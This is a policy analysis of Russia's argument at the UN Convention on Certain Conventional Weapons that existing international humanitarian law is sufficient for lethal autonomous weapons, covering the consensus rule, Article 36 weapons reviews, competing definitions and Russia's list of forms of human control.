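# Russia's argument that existing humanitarian law is enough for autonomous weapons

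## What is the dispute about, and how does the CCW decide?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, although governments still argue over the exact definition. Nearly all governments accept that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties may fight a war, applies to these weapons, but they disagree on whether it is enough. Russia holds that it is, and has argued since 2017 at the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva that a new treaty would be premature. Most other governments at those talks want a treaty.

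The weapons include some loitering munitions that circle over an area and dive on any radar that switches on, and newer systems that use artificial intelligence to recognise vehicles or people in camera images. Armed forces have already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the eve of the latest conference. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the way its members make decisions has shaped the dispute almost as much as the legal arguments.

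### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law comes mainly from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and custom, which is practice that states follow because they consider it law. Both sides repeatedly cite the same few rules.

The rule of distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. A drone crew may strike a tank but not the farm tractor parked beside it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander may not level an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means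 that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. A pilot who finds that a supposed troop convoy consists of refugees must break off the attack.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An army considering a munition that finds vehicles by their heat would have to check, for instance, whether the munition can tell an armoured carrier from a bus. Each state conducts this review itself, and no outside body checks the result. Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, so the treaty does not require them to conduct these reviews, though the United States does so under its own policy.

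Under the Martens clause, people whom no treaty rule covers are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Because of it, an army that fields a swarm of small drones to hunt individual soldiers cannot argue that every use of the swarm is lawful because no rule specifically bans it. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can forbid by itself.

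Under existing law, commanders are responsible for unlawful attacks they order, and for those by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The state is responsible for its forces' conduct and may owe reparation. If a battery commander fires a homing munition into a crowded market, it is no defence that the munition's sensor picked the final target.

All these duties fall on people and states. The difficulty with an autonomous weapon is that whoever launches it has to judge distinction and proportionality before knowing exactly what it will hit, or when. Supporters of a treaty believe that the existing rules give too little guidance on how far ahead, and with how much uncertainty, a person may make that judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote respect for IHL, also believes that the law does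 not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons, according to The Straits Times. Russia denies that the existing law is insufficient.

### A framework treaty that runs on consensus

The CCW consists of a short convention with general provisions and separate protocols that contain the bans and restrictions. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Article 8 allows any party to propose another protocol on a category of weapon that these do not cover. Supporters of a treaty on LAWS have a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

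States join each protocol separately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention as of March 2025, but only 111 to the protocol on lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants. A new protocol would not displace older law, since Article 2 of the convention, as reproduced by the Latin American security network RESDAL, rules out any reading that detracts from a party's other international obligations. So a government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could stay out of it. The decision rule also lets it stop other states from writing the protocol in the CCW at all.

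The CCW decides by consensus. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UN disarmament officials, distinguish this from unanimity. Consensus exists when no state formally objects, so a state may let a text pass even if it dislikes parts of it. The CCW cannot vote when consensus fails. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the rule on decisions refers only to Article 8 of the convention, and none of the 52 rules provides for a ballot. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but in the CCW a single objecting country can block a mandate, as Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out.

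The difference between consensus and voting can decide whether a treaty exists. When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took it from a conference bound by consensus to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Critics call consensus a de facto veto. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, it also lets governments that share an objector's view keep quiet while one delegation takes the blame. They say the main benefit of the rule for the CCW is that it has helped to bring in a wide range of states, including militarily significant ones. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those states would bind few of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

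A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work on LAWS. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, it is open to every CCW party, alongside observer states, international organisations and campaigners. The group reports to the annual meeting of the parties or to the Review Conference, held every five years, and these bodies set its mandate. The mandate may be to discuss, which means exchanging views or drafting elements of a text, or to negotiate a treaty. Because decisions require consensus, objections could block a protocol on LAWS in the expert group, when the parties decide on a negotiating mandate, or when they adopt the result.

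### The talks from 2014 to 2026

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. At the end of 2016 they created the GGE, which first met in 2017.

In 2018 the group agreed on ten guiding principles. It added an eleventh in 2019, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the CCW parties adopted the full set that November. The first principle is that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including LAWS. Others require that humans remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that LAWS operate within a responsible chain of human command. Another, in wording close to Article 36, requires states to check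 the legality of new weapons. The principles also describe the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue.

Russia can cite several of these principles in its favour, but governments agreed only that IHL applies and left open whether it is enough. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) introduces the first ten by noting the "potential challenges" that the technology poses to IHL, and records that the group affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions.

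Progress was slow in the following years. The GGE met for 20 days in 2021 but adopted no substantive report. The Review Conference that December nevertheless affirmed that nobody may use a lethal autonomous weapon that is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or is otherwise incapable of use in accordance with IHL.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the record of the parties' 2025 meeting, contains the full mandate. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, the country that chaired the group. Opposed governments could agree on the wording because an "instrument"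 can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and because formulating elements of an instrument falls short of negotiating one.

Each side later stressed the part of the mandate that suited it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Norway's delegate pointed out that the mandate had specifically asked for elements of an instrument, and called for negotiations on one. Israel's delegate recalled that the outcome did not prejudge the nature of anything. By then the GGE had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the mandate and had adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. Since its second session of 2024, it had worked on a draft from its Chair, known as the rolling text. The Review Conference that was to decide on the next step opened on 16 November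 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives its end date as Saturday 21 November, a day later than scheduled.

### Who wants what

The main positions predate the current mandate. The GGE's 2018 report recorded proposals for a treaty, for a political declaration and for more clarity on how to carry out existing obligations, along with the view that no further legal measures were needed.

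The largest camp wants a treaty with two tiers: a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and regulation of the rest. New Zealand's delegate asked for such a treaty in September 2026, and Austria, Brazil and Mexico also called for negotiations. Draft texts have existed for years. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes one by Chile and Mexico and a complete "Protocol VI" from eight countries, among them Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. Part of the first tier would only repeat what the parties affirmed in 2021, which helps those who call a treaty superfluous. But many supporters also want specific limits that the parties have not agreed to. The ICRC, for example, asks for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that are unpredictable.

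Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against. The CCW has only 128 parties, so the 130 must include countries outside it, which have no say in its decisions. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) gives a narrower count of governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

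A second group has preferred to restate existing law and add guidance. In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a document that set out the relevant IHL requirements together with non-binding principles and good practices. The United Kingdom separately suggested a manual on how IHL applies at each stage of a weapon's life. Some states are harder to place. France said in September 2026 that it could support a negotiating mandate but would work towards any mandate that commanded consensus. Singapore's delegate said many see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons.

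Russia is among the states that see no need for new law. Its delegate told the September meeting that Russia did "not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He said that human control over these weapons matters but each state should choose the forms and methods of that control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. He also welcomed the group's consensus report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. Russia thus objects to new obligations but can accept an agreed text that creates none.

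Like Russia, the United States regards existing international law as sufficient, opposes binding rules and wants the subject to stay in the CCW. The two disagree about how much work remains to be done on that law. In September the American delegate wanted the group to explain how IHL rules apply to LAWS, settle when a modified system needs a new legal review, and set up subgroups on legal and technical questions. Before the November conference the United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Such an agreement would impose no new duties, but it could contain a common account of what the law requires of those who use these weapons, including how they should control them, and Russia wants each state to decide that for itself.

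## Why does Russia say existing law is enough, and does that follow?

Russia agrees with nearly every other government that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. It argues from this that the law needs no addition, a conclusion most governments reject. Russia has made this case in working papers for the GGE in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

1. IHL covers every weapon. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia wrote that the restrictions and principles of IHL apply to all types of weapons without exception.
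2. The limits that IHL places on attacks therefore bind LAWS. Russia listed them in *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019): no indiscriminate or disproportionate use, no use against civilians, and no use without precautions to protect civilians.
3. Article 36 stops unlawful weapons before they enter service. Russia says it checks its own prototypes at every stage of development and keeps checking once the weapons are in operation.
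4. Someone is always responsible. In Russia's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, that person is the official who assigns the mission and orders the use. States and individuals, including manufacturers, also answer for decisions to develop the technology.
5. The law therefore needs no "modernization" or adaptation.
6. Any remaining concern is about compliance, and the remedy is "faithful implementation" of the rules that exist.

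Russia also argues that the standards in the Martens clause, humanity and public conscience, cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for banning a type of weapon. It says LAWS would reduce unintended strikes on civilians by avoiding mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. In 2022, according to Anand and Puscas, it added that machines do not act out of revenge, panic or exasperation.

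The claim about the Martens clause is defensible as a description of current law, but it has little bearing on whether to write a treaty, because governments can ban a weapon by treaty for any reason they agree on. Those who invoke the clause usually do so alongside the ordinary rules. Finland, for instance, wanted the GGE's text to mention the clause in the section on IHL, according to a United Nations transcript.

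### What changed between the papers

Russia's core argument has stayed the same since 2019, and Russia still insists that existing, highly automated systems should not be put in a special category for restriction. It has mainly added supporting arguments. The 2019 paper did not mention the Martens clause, and on responsibility it said only that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use LAWS. In 2021 Russia explicitly called existing regulation "sufficient" and opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

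The 2022 paper, *Application of International Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, dealt largely with Russia's own armed forces. In Anand and Puscas's summary, Russia described legal training for troops, legal checks on draft combat documents and legal advice to commanders, and relied on the IHL manual its forces adopted in 2001. In 2024 Russia based its argument on what the text of Article 36 leaves out.

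In 2021 Russia wrote that the law does not need to be modernised. In its 2024 submission it said only that it saw no convincing reasons for "immediate" restrictions or for modernising the law, which left more room for a later change of mind. But that November it repeated to the UN General Assembly that IHL needs no modernising or adapting, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Russia has meanwhile grown more confident about the technology. In 2019 it presumed that "potential" LAWS could outperform human operators, and by 2024 it called this common knowledge, but it gave no figures either time.

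### Does "applies" mean "suffices"?

A rule can apply to a situation without determining what to do in it. The proportionality rule applies to a munition that circles over a town for six hours, but no rule states how long a commander's estimate of civilian harm remains valid after launch.

In 2022 the United Kingdom listed such questions, including what failure rate is acceptable, how different levels of autonomy affect the assessment of proportionality, and how commanders might abort an attack. The list is evidence against the idea that the only thing missing is compliance with existing law. It does not prove that states need new binding law, since the British government wanted a manual rather than a treaty.

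In a paper that Anand and Puscas summarise, Chile and Mexico argued that the drafters of international humanitarian law assumed a human being would weigh distinction, proportionality and precautions at the moment of using force. Russia's implicit reply is that the official who plans the mission weighs them beforehand. That reply is fair for a cruise missile aimed at a known bridge, but weaker for a system that later finds its own targets in surroundings the official has not seen.

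Russia has a better point about the first tier of the proposed treaty, because using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful. Even supporters have blurred the difference between a new ban and the existing one. In 2022 most states in the GGE backed an approach under which some systems would be "prohibited, or deemed already unlawful", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring programme. A treaty containing only that provision would add very little to existing law.

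Russia's 2022 paper discussed only prohibitions on use, but the actual proposals contain more. The eight-country draft for a "Protocol VI" would also ban developing, producing, possessing and transferring such weapons, and would require the parties to meet every year and report on their compliance. Chile and Mexico would ban systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, which gives engineers and lawyers a more definite standard to test than "incapable of compliance".

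Some proposals would also forbid things that IHL now allows. In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) combined its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people with a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Under current law, soldiers are normally lawful targets, and so is a farmhouse while troops fire from it, because that use makes it a military objective. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not the farmhouse. Since existing law doesn't already forbid such attacks, Russia has to show that the extra limits are unwise, and it has offered much less argument for that claim.

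The parties to the CCW have added specific bans to general rules before. In 1995, the rule against unnecessary suffering already applied to lasers, but the parties still adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. This spared them from arguing case by case over whether such blindness counts as unnecessary suffering. The protocol also bans transfers of these weapons. In 2022, China cited it as a model for LAWS, but only for weapons that combine five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they kill indiscriminately.

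The ban on blinding lasers shows that a specific ban can be useful even where general rules already apply. But a ban on LAWS may be harder to write, because blinding lasers can be identified by one distinctive effect on the human body, while many lawful weapons are autonomous to some degree.

Mines may be the closer comparison. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine strikes without a soldier choosing the victim at that moment, and the CCW parties wrote detailed rules for mines even though distinction and proportionality already applied. In a paper to the CCW parties in November 2024, Russia called the amended protocol on mines an effective mechanism against their improper use and urged more states to join the convention's protocols.

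### Why object to writing the law down?

Supporters of a new instrument say they want to make the old rules usable. According to the transcript of the GGE's March 2026 session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the French delegate said the text should clarify how IHL applies to weapons that IHL's drafters had not imagined. He said this would give armed forces legal certainty without revolutionising the conduct of hostilities. Ireland agreed that the group should do more than restate rules. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the ICRC also asked for clarification and for specific additional measures.

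In September 2026, Austria warned the preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. If each army decides for itself how much uncertainty about a target the law tolerates, one army's lawyers may approve a strike that another's would reject. Bode and colleagues (2023), who compared Chinese, Russian and American practice, argue that without agreed legal norms, the way states use these weapons will keep shaping the standard.

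The United States and several of its allies have tried to meet this concern without departing from existing law. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States tabled draft articles with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL. Four more countries joined for the 2024 version. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The original six had already set out similar principles in 2022, including that states should not design weapons to attack civilians, or design autonomous functions to conduct attacks for which no human command would be responsible.

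Russia considers existing law complete, yet it resists a text that would spell that law out, because of its objections to rules on LAWS in general. It believes that such texts sort weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the political preferences of some states. It says they introduce concepts, such as meaningful human control, that have no basis in law. It also fears that they would single out systems whose automation, in its view, makes them accurate enough to comply with IHL.

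This argument has some merit. Even the French delegate saw no purpose in standards solely for autonomous weapons if they risked fragmenting IHL. Restating a rule also means choosing an interpretation of it. According to a United Nations transcript, when the GGE discussed one paragraph on precautions, its Chair observed that nobody contested the core meaning but delegations disagreed over which words accurately reflected existing obligations. A state that dislikes the majority's interpretation therefore has good reason to prefer no text.

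But this defence weakens the claim that existing law is enough. If governments cannot agree on what the existing rules require of an autonomous weapon, their armed forces are not working to the same requirements. Russia has acknowledged that how the rules apply needs more work. It called for an examination of the subject in 2019, and in November 2024 it offered to continue that work in the GGE. It also joined the consensus on the group's 2026 report, which affirms that IHL applies to these systems and includes related prohibitions.

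Russia also makes this argument about other weapons. In its November 2024 paper to the CCW parties, it rejected calls to revise the protocol on incendiary weapons and said existing law should deal with the humanitarian risks of anti-vehicle mines. It considered the use of explosive weapons in densely populated areas "already sufficiently regulated" by IHL. Each of these positions may be right, but together they suggest that Russia's view of LAWS comes less from studying autonomy than from a settled reluctance to accept new limits on conventional weapons.

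### Who checks the weapon, and who answers for it?

Russia's argument relies heavily on Article 36. Yet Russia points out in its 2024 submission that the article does not specify how to conduct a review, or require states to publish the results or share information about them. Russia concludes from this that states regulate reviews well enough at national level, and that a universal mandatory mechanism is unnecessary.

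Russia's description of Article 36 is accurate, but its conclusion does not follow. The article does not prescribe a common review method, so states have no present duty to use one. That does not settle whether they should have such a duty, and supporters of common standards cite the same omission as their reason for wanting them. If outsiders cannot see a review, other governments cannot tell whether it was rigorous or perfunctory, so they cannot check Russia's claim that its national system confirms compliance with Article 36.

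Russia's case for keeping reviews national is stronger on practical grounds. An enemy could learn how to defeat a targeting system from its test results, and manufacturers have trade secrets to protect. States also keep their reviews of missiles and artillery confidential, so confidential reviews of autonomous weapons would not be unusual. Russia does not object to a voluntary exchange of good practice within those limits. Australia, for example, held expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons and reported on them to the GGE in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

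States with the poorest reviews have the least reason to join a voluntary exchange. Such an exchange also leaves open whether machine learning means that a weapon needs a second review, a question on the British list of 2022. Russia says it continues its checks during operation, so a rule on this point might require little change from it. In the GGE's final discussions, one delegation stressed the need to keep provisions on reviews after substantive modifications, according to a United Nations transcript. States could agree on when a new review is due and what it must cover without publishing any results, so Russia's concern for secrecy does not answer this more modest proposal. Better reviews would still not be enough, because a review assesses a weapon in advance and cannot establish whether a particular attack is proportionate. A group of 23 countries told the GGE in 2022 that reviews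 were an important complement to other rules but insufficient alone.

Russia's account of responsibility has a similar gap. Russia holds the official who gives the order responsible, and expects that official to have adequate knowledge of how the system works. But criminal responsibility for a war crime generally depends on what a person intended or knew. Suppose a trained officer sends a properly tested system against an armoured column, and it mistakes a line of ambulances for the column in a way that nobody foresaw. A court might find no one guilty. The same problem already arises when a guided missile malfunctions, but autonomy could make such cases more common and harder to investigate. Naming the responsible officer does not supply the evidence an investigator would need. Finland, France, Germany and four other European countries therefore proposed that states should be able, after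 an attack, to reconstruct what a system did, and should have procedures for reporting and investigating violations.

### The comparison with information security

Russia does want new binding law for information and communications technology. A permanent UN forum on the security of this technology held its first plenary session in New York in July 2026. The Russian delegation stressed the need for legally binding agreements there, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for information security. Russia had already called for an international legal regime to guarantee security in the use of these technologies in its 2022 paper on LAWS, the same paper in which it argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

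Russia can consistently say that existing law is enough for LAWS but not for hostile activity on computer networks. IHL is a detailed body of rules for armed conflict, where governments mainly use weapons such as LAWS. Much hostile activity on computer networks happens in peacetime, when IHL does not apply and no comparable set of rules takes its place.

Russia cannot consistently argue that new law is unnecessary wherever existing law already applies. A UN expert group that included Russia agreed in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of information technology, yet Russia has kept asking for a treaty in that field. There it accepts that general rules can apply and still leave too much open. Russia therefore has to show that the existing rules are adequate for LAWS in particular, which is the point its papers cover most briefly.

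### "Faithful implementation" and the war in Ukraine

If compliance is the real problem, one would expect Russia to favour ways of checking it, but its record on this is poor. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for a standing fact-finding commission, and states that accept its competence in advance allow one another to request inquiries into alleged serious violations. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, some months after its March working paper had urged other states to withdraw their reservations to the same protocol. It had earlier opposed a plan for regular reporting on compliance with the Geneva Conventions, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Refuses to Report on Compliance With Geneva Conventions*. Opponents of that plan feared the reports would become politicised.

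The withdrawal did not change any rule on how Russia may fight, so it does not refute the claim that the rules are adequate. States had also hardly ever used the commission, which limits the practical loss. But the withdrawal still matters because Russia asks other governments to rely on good-faith compliance instead of new law, while making its own compliance harder for them to examine.

The war in Ukraine has given critics further grounds for doubt. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) cites UN figures showing that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. Many of these drones are first-person-view models, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed. Since mid-2025 Russian forces have used versions guided through a fibre-optic cable, which the other side cannot jam and which lets the pilot call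 off an attack until the last moment. In Geneva, Russia recommends this kind of timely intervention as a safeguard, but Mako reports that Russian pilots have also used that control to hunt civilians deliberately, in what people have called a "human safari". The manual that Russia relied on in its 2022 paper does not excuse this. Wallach (2022) argues from its text, in *Russian Leaders Know They're Committing War Crimes*, that Russian commanders know their conduct in Ukraine is criminal.

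Mako concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enhanced systems are more likely to erode compliance than to improve it. The casualty figures support part of this conclusion. They are evidence against the idea that precise weapons protect civilians by themselves, since precision helps a pilot who wants to hit a civilian as much as one who wants to avoid one. But Russia's claim was about unintended strikes, and the totals do not separate mistakes from deliberate attacks, or the effect of better technology from the effect of launching many more drones.

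They show even less about gaps in the rules on autonomy, because human operators controlled most of these drones. The evidence so far fits Russia's view that the problem is compliance, though it also discredits Russia's own compliance. A pilot who chases a cyclist down a road with a camera drone is breaking the existing rule of distinction, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the attack.

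## Why does Russia call a treaty premature and leave human control to each state?

Russia also argues that it is too early for a treaty, an objection that could stand even if existing law had gaps. But its reasons have changed over the years, and it has not said what would make the time right.

### From "working samples" to a "basic language"

Russia made the argument in a working paper in November 2017, when the GGE first met. According to Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, which quotes the paper, Russia said the main problem in the discussion was the "lack of working samples" of LAWS. It considered LAWS a broad, complex class of weapons that people understood only approximately, so it saw no case for preventive restrictions. It also warned that work on LAWS could restrict peaceful technologies, because civilian and military developers use the same ones.

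Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought this was at odds with Russian companies' claims that they were developing autonomous weapons. Other participants noted that Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, was less critical, telling Defense One that Russians were also unsure how AI would work on the battlefield. Scharre and Bendett may both have been right, since the companies' marketing does not prove that their weapons worked.

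In April 2018 Russia put more emphasis on definitions. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Some governments counted semi-autonomous and automated systems as LAWS and believed that armies already used them widely, while others thought that no LAWS existed yet. Russia doubted that the group could make much progress until it agreed on what LAWS were.

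Russia later extended its objection beyond a treaty. In 2021 it called it premature even to discuss negotiating "rules of conduct", and in 2024 it repeated this about "rules of behaviour". Such rules need not be binding, and a voluntary code is easy to revise if the technology develops unexpectedly. The danger of locking a mistake into a treaty therefore can't explain this wider objection.

In a June 2026 position paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation (2026) said the world was at the "very beginning" of the discussion and that talks on restrictions were premature until states had agreed on a "basic language". The GGE had been meeting for almost nine years at that point.

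### When would the time be right?

Russia's papers contain several conditions for a treaty, though Russia has never named a test for when one would stop being premature. In 2017 it wanted working systems to exist first. Since 2018 it has wanted a definition that describes the types of weapons covered, allows for future development, and makes sense to scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. The definition must also not hold back civilian research or rest on functions alone.

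Russia argues that it is too early to regulate autonomous weapons before working systems exist, but it does not count highly automated systems now in service as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A new weapon could therefore avoid special rules even once it works, because it may then qualify as an existing system. Russia could answer that the exemption is meant for systems such as today's air defences and would not cover a truly autonomous weapon. But its papers give no threshold at which a new weapon would lose the exemption.

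Russia also can no longer credibly argue, as it did in 2017, that too little is known about the technology, because it now speaks confidently about the benefits. Governments that know enough to predict that these weapons will spare civilians can also discuss the conditions under which that prediction holds.

A definition can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet if it describes what a weapon does. The CCW's amended protocol on mines defines a mine by where it lies and by whether the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle sets it off. The definition therefore covers mines with fuses designed after states adopted the protocol in 1996, while a list of weapon types would have become outdated much faster.

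Russia wants a definition that describes types of weapons, and it has a serious reason for distrusting one based on functions. It pointed out in 2018 that a definition based only on identifying a target and giving the command to strike would cover many systems that armies already use. But states could write exceptions into a functional definition rather than wait for the technology to settle, which it may never do.

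### One munition, three definitions

In 2019, Russia proposed defining LAWS as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". In 2024 it added the words "fully autonomous". It also opposes including drones in discussions of LAWS because it regards unmanned aircraft as highly automated systems.

The Russian defence ministry had used a much broader definition the year before. According to the 2018 paper, the ministry defined an "autonomous weapons system" as unmanned equipment that could work autonomously, under an operator's remote control, or both. That definition also excluded munitions.

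Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to search twenty square kilometres of farmland for an hour and dive on any armoured carrier of a particular model. Nobody watches the search or approves the strike.

Russia's definition excludes ordnance, so it does not cover this loitering munition, which carries its own warhead and blows up with its target. The Russian term for a loitering munition, *barrazhiruyushchiy boyepripas*, contains the same word for munition as the Russian text of the definition. The exclusion of drones may also apply. If choosing the area and the vehicle type counts as involvement by the operator, the munition falls outside the definition for that reason too.

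A wider problem is that the definition's scope depends on what counts as involvement. Russia wrote in 2018 that an autonomous system, however advanced, cannot perform its functions "without a human behind it". If planning the mission counts as involvement, no weapon meets the definition. If only steering the weapon or approving its strikes counts, the definition covers an armed ground robot that searches the same farmland for the same carriers, but not the munition, even if both run the same software. Whether the definition covers a weapon then depends on what carries the software, which has little to do with who picks the target.

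The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, takes a different approach. It characterises LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This covers the munition, which can do all three. Although the crew set the vehicle type, a system remains a LAWS under the text even if an operator sets the target's parameters or uses it only to destroy objects.

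Paragraph 25 of the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 leads to the same result, but contains an exception. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded before the adoption that the group understood the paragraph to apply based on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers had in mind. On that understanding, the paragraph covers a system that determines which objects to attack after the crew names a class of targets, but not when the personnel have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets, such as a formation they have identified.

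The exception could apply on a different mission, in which a reconnaissance drone finds six carriers driving down a road and the crew sends the munition after that column. Norway's delegate had described almost this case in the debate on the draft three days earlier, according to the United Nations transcript. He understood a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road to be a specific group, but not three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had singled out each of them. The December text had no such exception, so it probably still covers the munition on this second mission.

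| Mission | Russia's definition | December 2025 text | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition searches an area for any carrier of one model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Same munition attacks a column the crew has identified | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Armed ground robot searches the area for the same carriers | Covered only if planning the mission is not "involvement" | Covered | Covered |

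Under paragraph 25, the same munition can apparently be a LAWS in one use and not in another, which is hard to reconcile with the Chair's emphasis on capability. During the drafting, Brazil raised the concern that a crew may select the column in open country but the munition may reach it in a village. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if the personnel had also determined the circumstances of the attack. Singapore objected that people can only anticipate those circumstances, not determine them in advance. China opposed making the exception depend on the moment of engagement. Its delegate said that armies have had weapons that activate passively since the First World War, and that such a condition would classify many of them as LAWS.

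These arguments support Russia's view that the line is hard to draw, but the GGE still drew one. Russia joined the consensus on a report that treats the munition on its first mission as a LAWS, although Russia's own definition does not. Russia has not given up that definition, because paragraph 25 is only a working characterisation and leaves future understandings open, as Türkiye stressed before the adoption. Less than three months after Russia asked for a "basic language", the GGE had agreed on much of one.

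The Chair told the preparatory meeting the following week that the characterisation "seeks to withstand the test of time". Russia has wanted much the same from a definition since 2018. Yet its delegate said at the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that Russia's position on regulating LAWS "remains unchanged". The lack of a common definition was therefore at most part of the reason Russia objected.

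### Human control, in forms each state chooses

In 2021 Russia committed itself to human control over LAWS however advanced they become. It has said since 2019 that the control system of such a weapon should allow a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to change what the weapon is doing and, if necessary, deactivate it. Russia does not specify that a person must run the upper-level system. It insists that states choose the forms of control for themselves, and that these need not include direct control.

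In its 2024 submission Russia listed eight means of control:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of targets
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- timely intervention and deactivation
- tests in real operating conditions
- access only for people who have mastered the procedures
- control over production
- control over disposal

Supporters of a treaty ask for much of what is on Russia's list. The December 2025 text also includes limits on targets, duration and area, as well as timely deactivation, realistic testing and training. It adds provisions that Russia's list lacks: states should restrict the number of attacks a system can make on its own, they should ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters (for example, by learning during the mission) without human intervention, and a human should assess the legal obligations. Russia's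 list also lacks the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Russia's list also includes measures that few treaty supporters would accept as human control over the use of force. One is good manufacturing, which makes the munition over the farmland less likely to malfunction but doesn't let a person choose which vehicle it hits.

Both sides list limits on tasks, targets, duration and area of use, and Russia wrote in 2021 that such limits could make LAWS more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. The two sides therefore disagree little about whether the limits are useful, but they disagree about whether states should have to adopt them. In Russia's wording, control "can be exercised" by the means on its list, so an army could rely on testing and training and set no limit on time or area.

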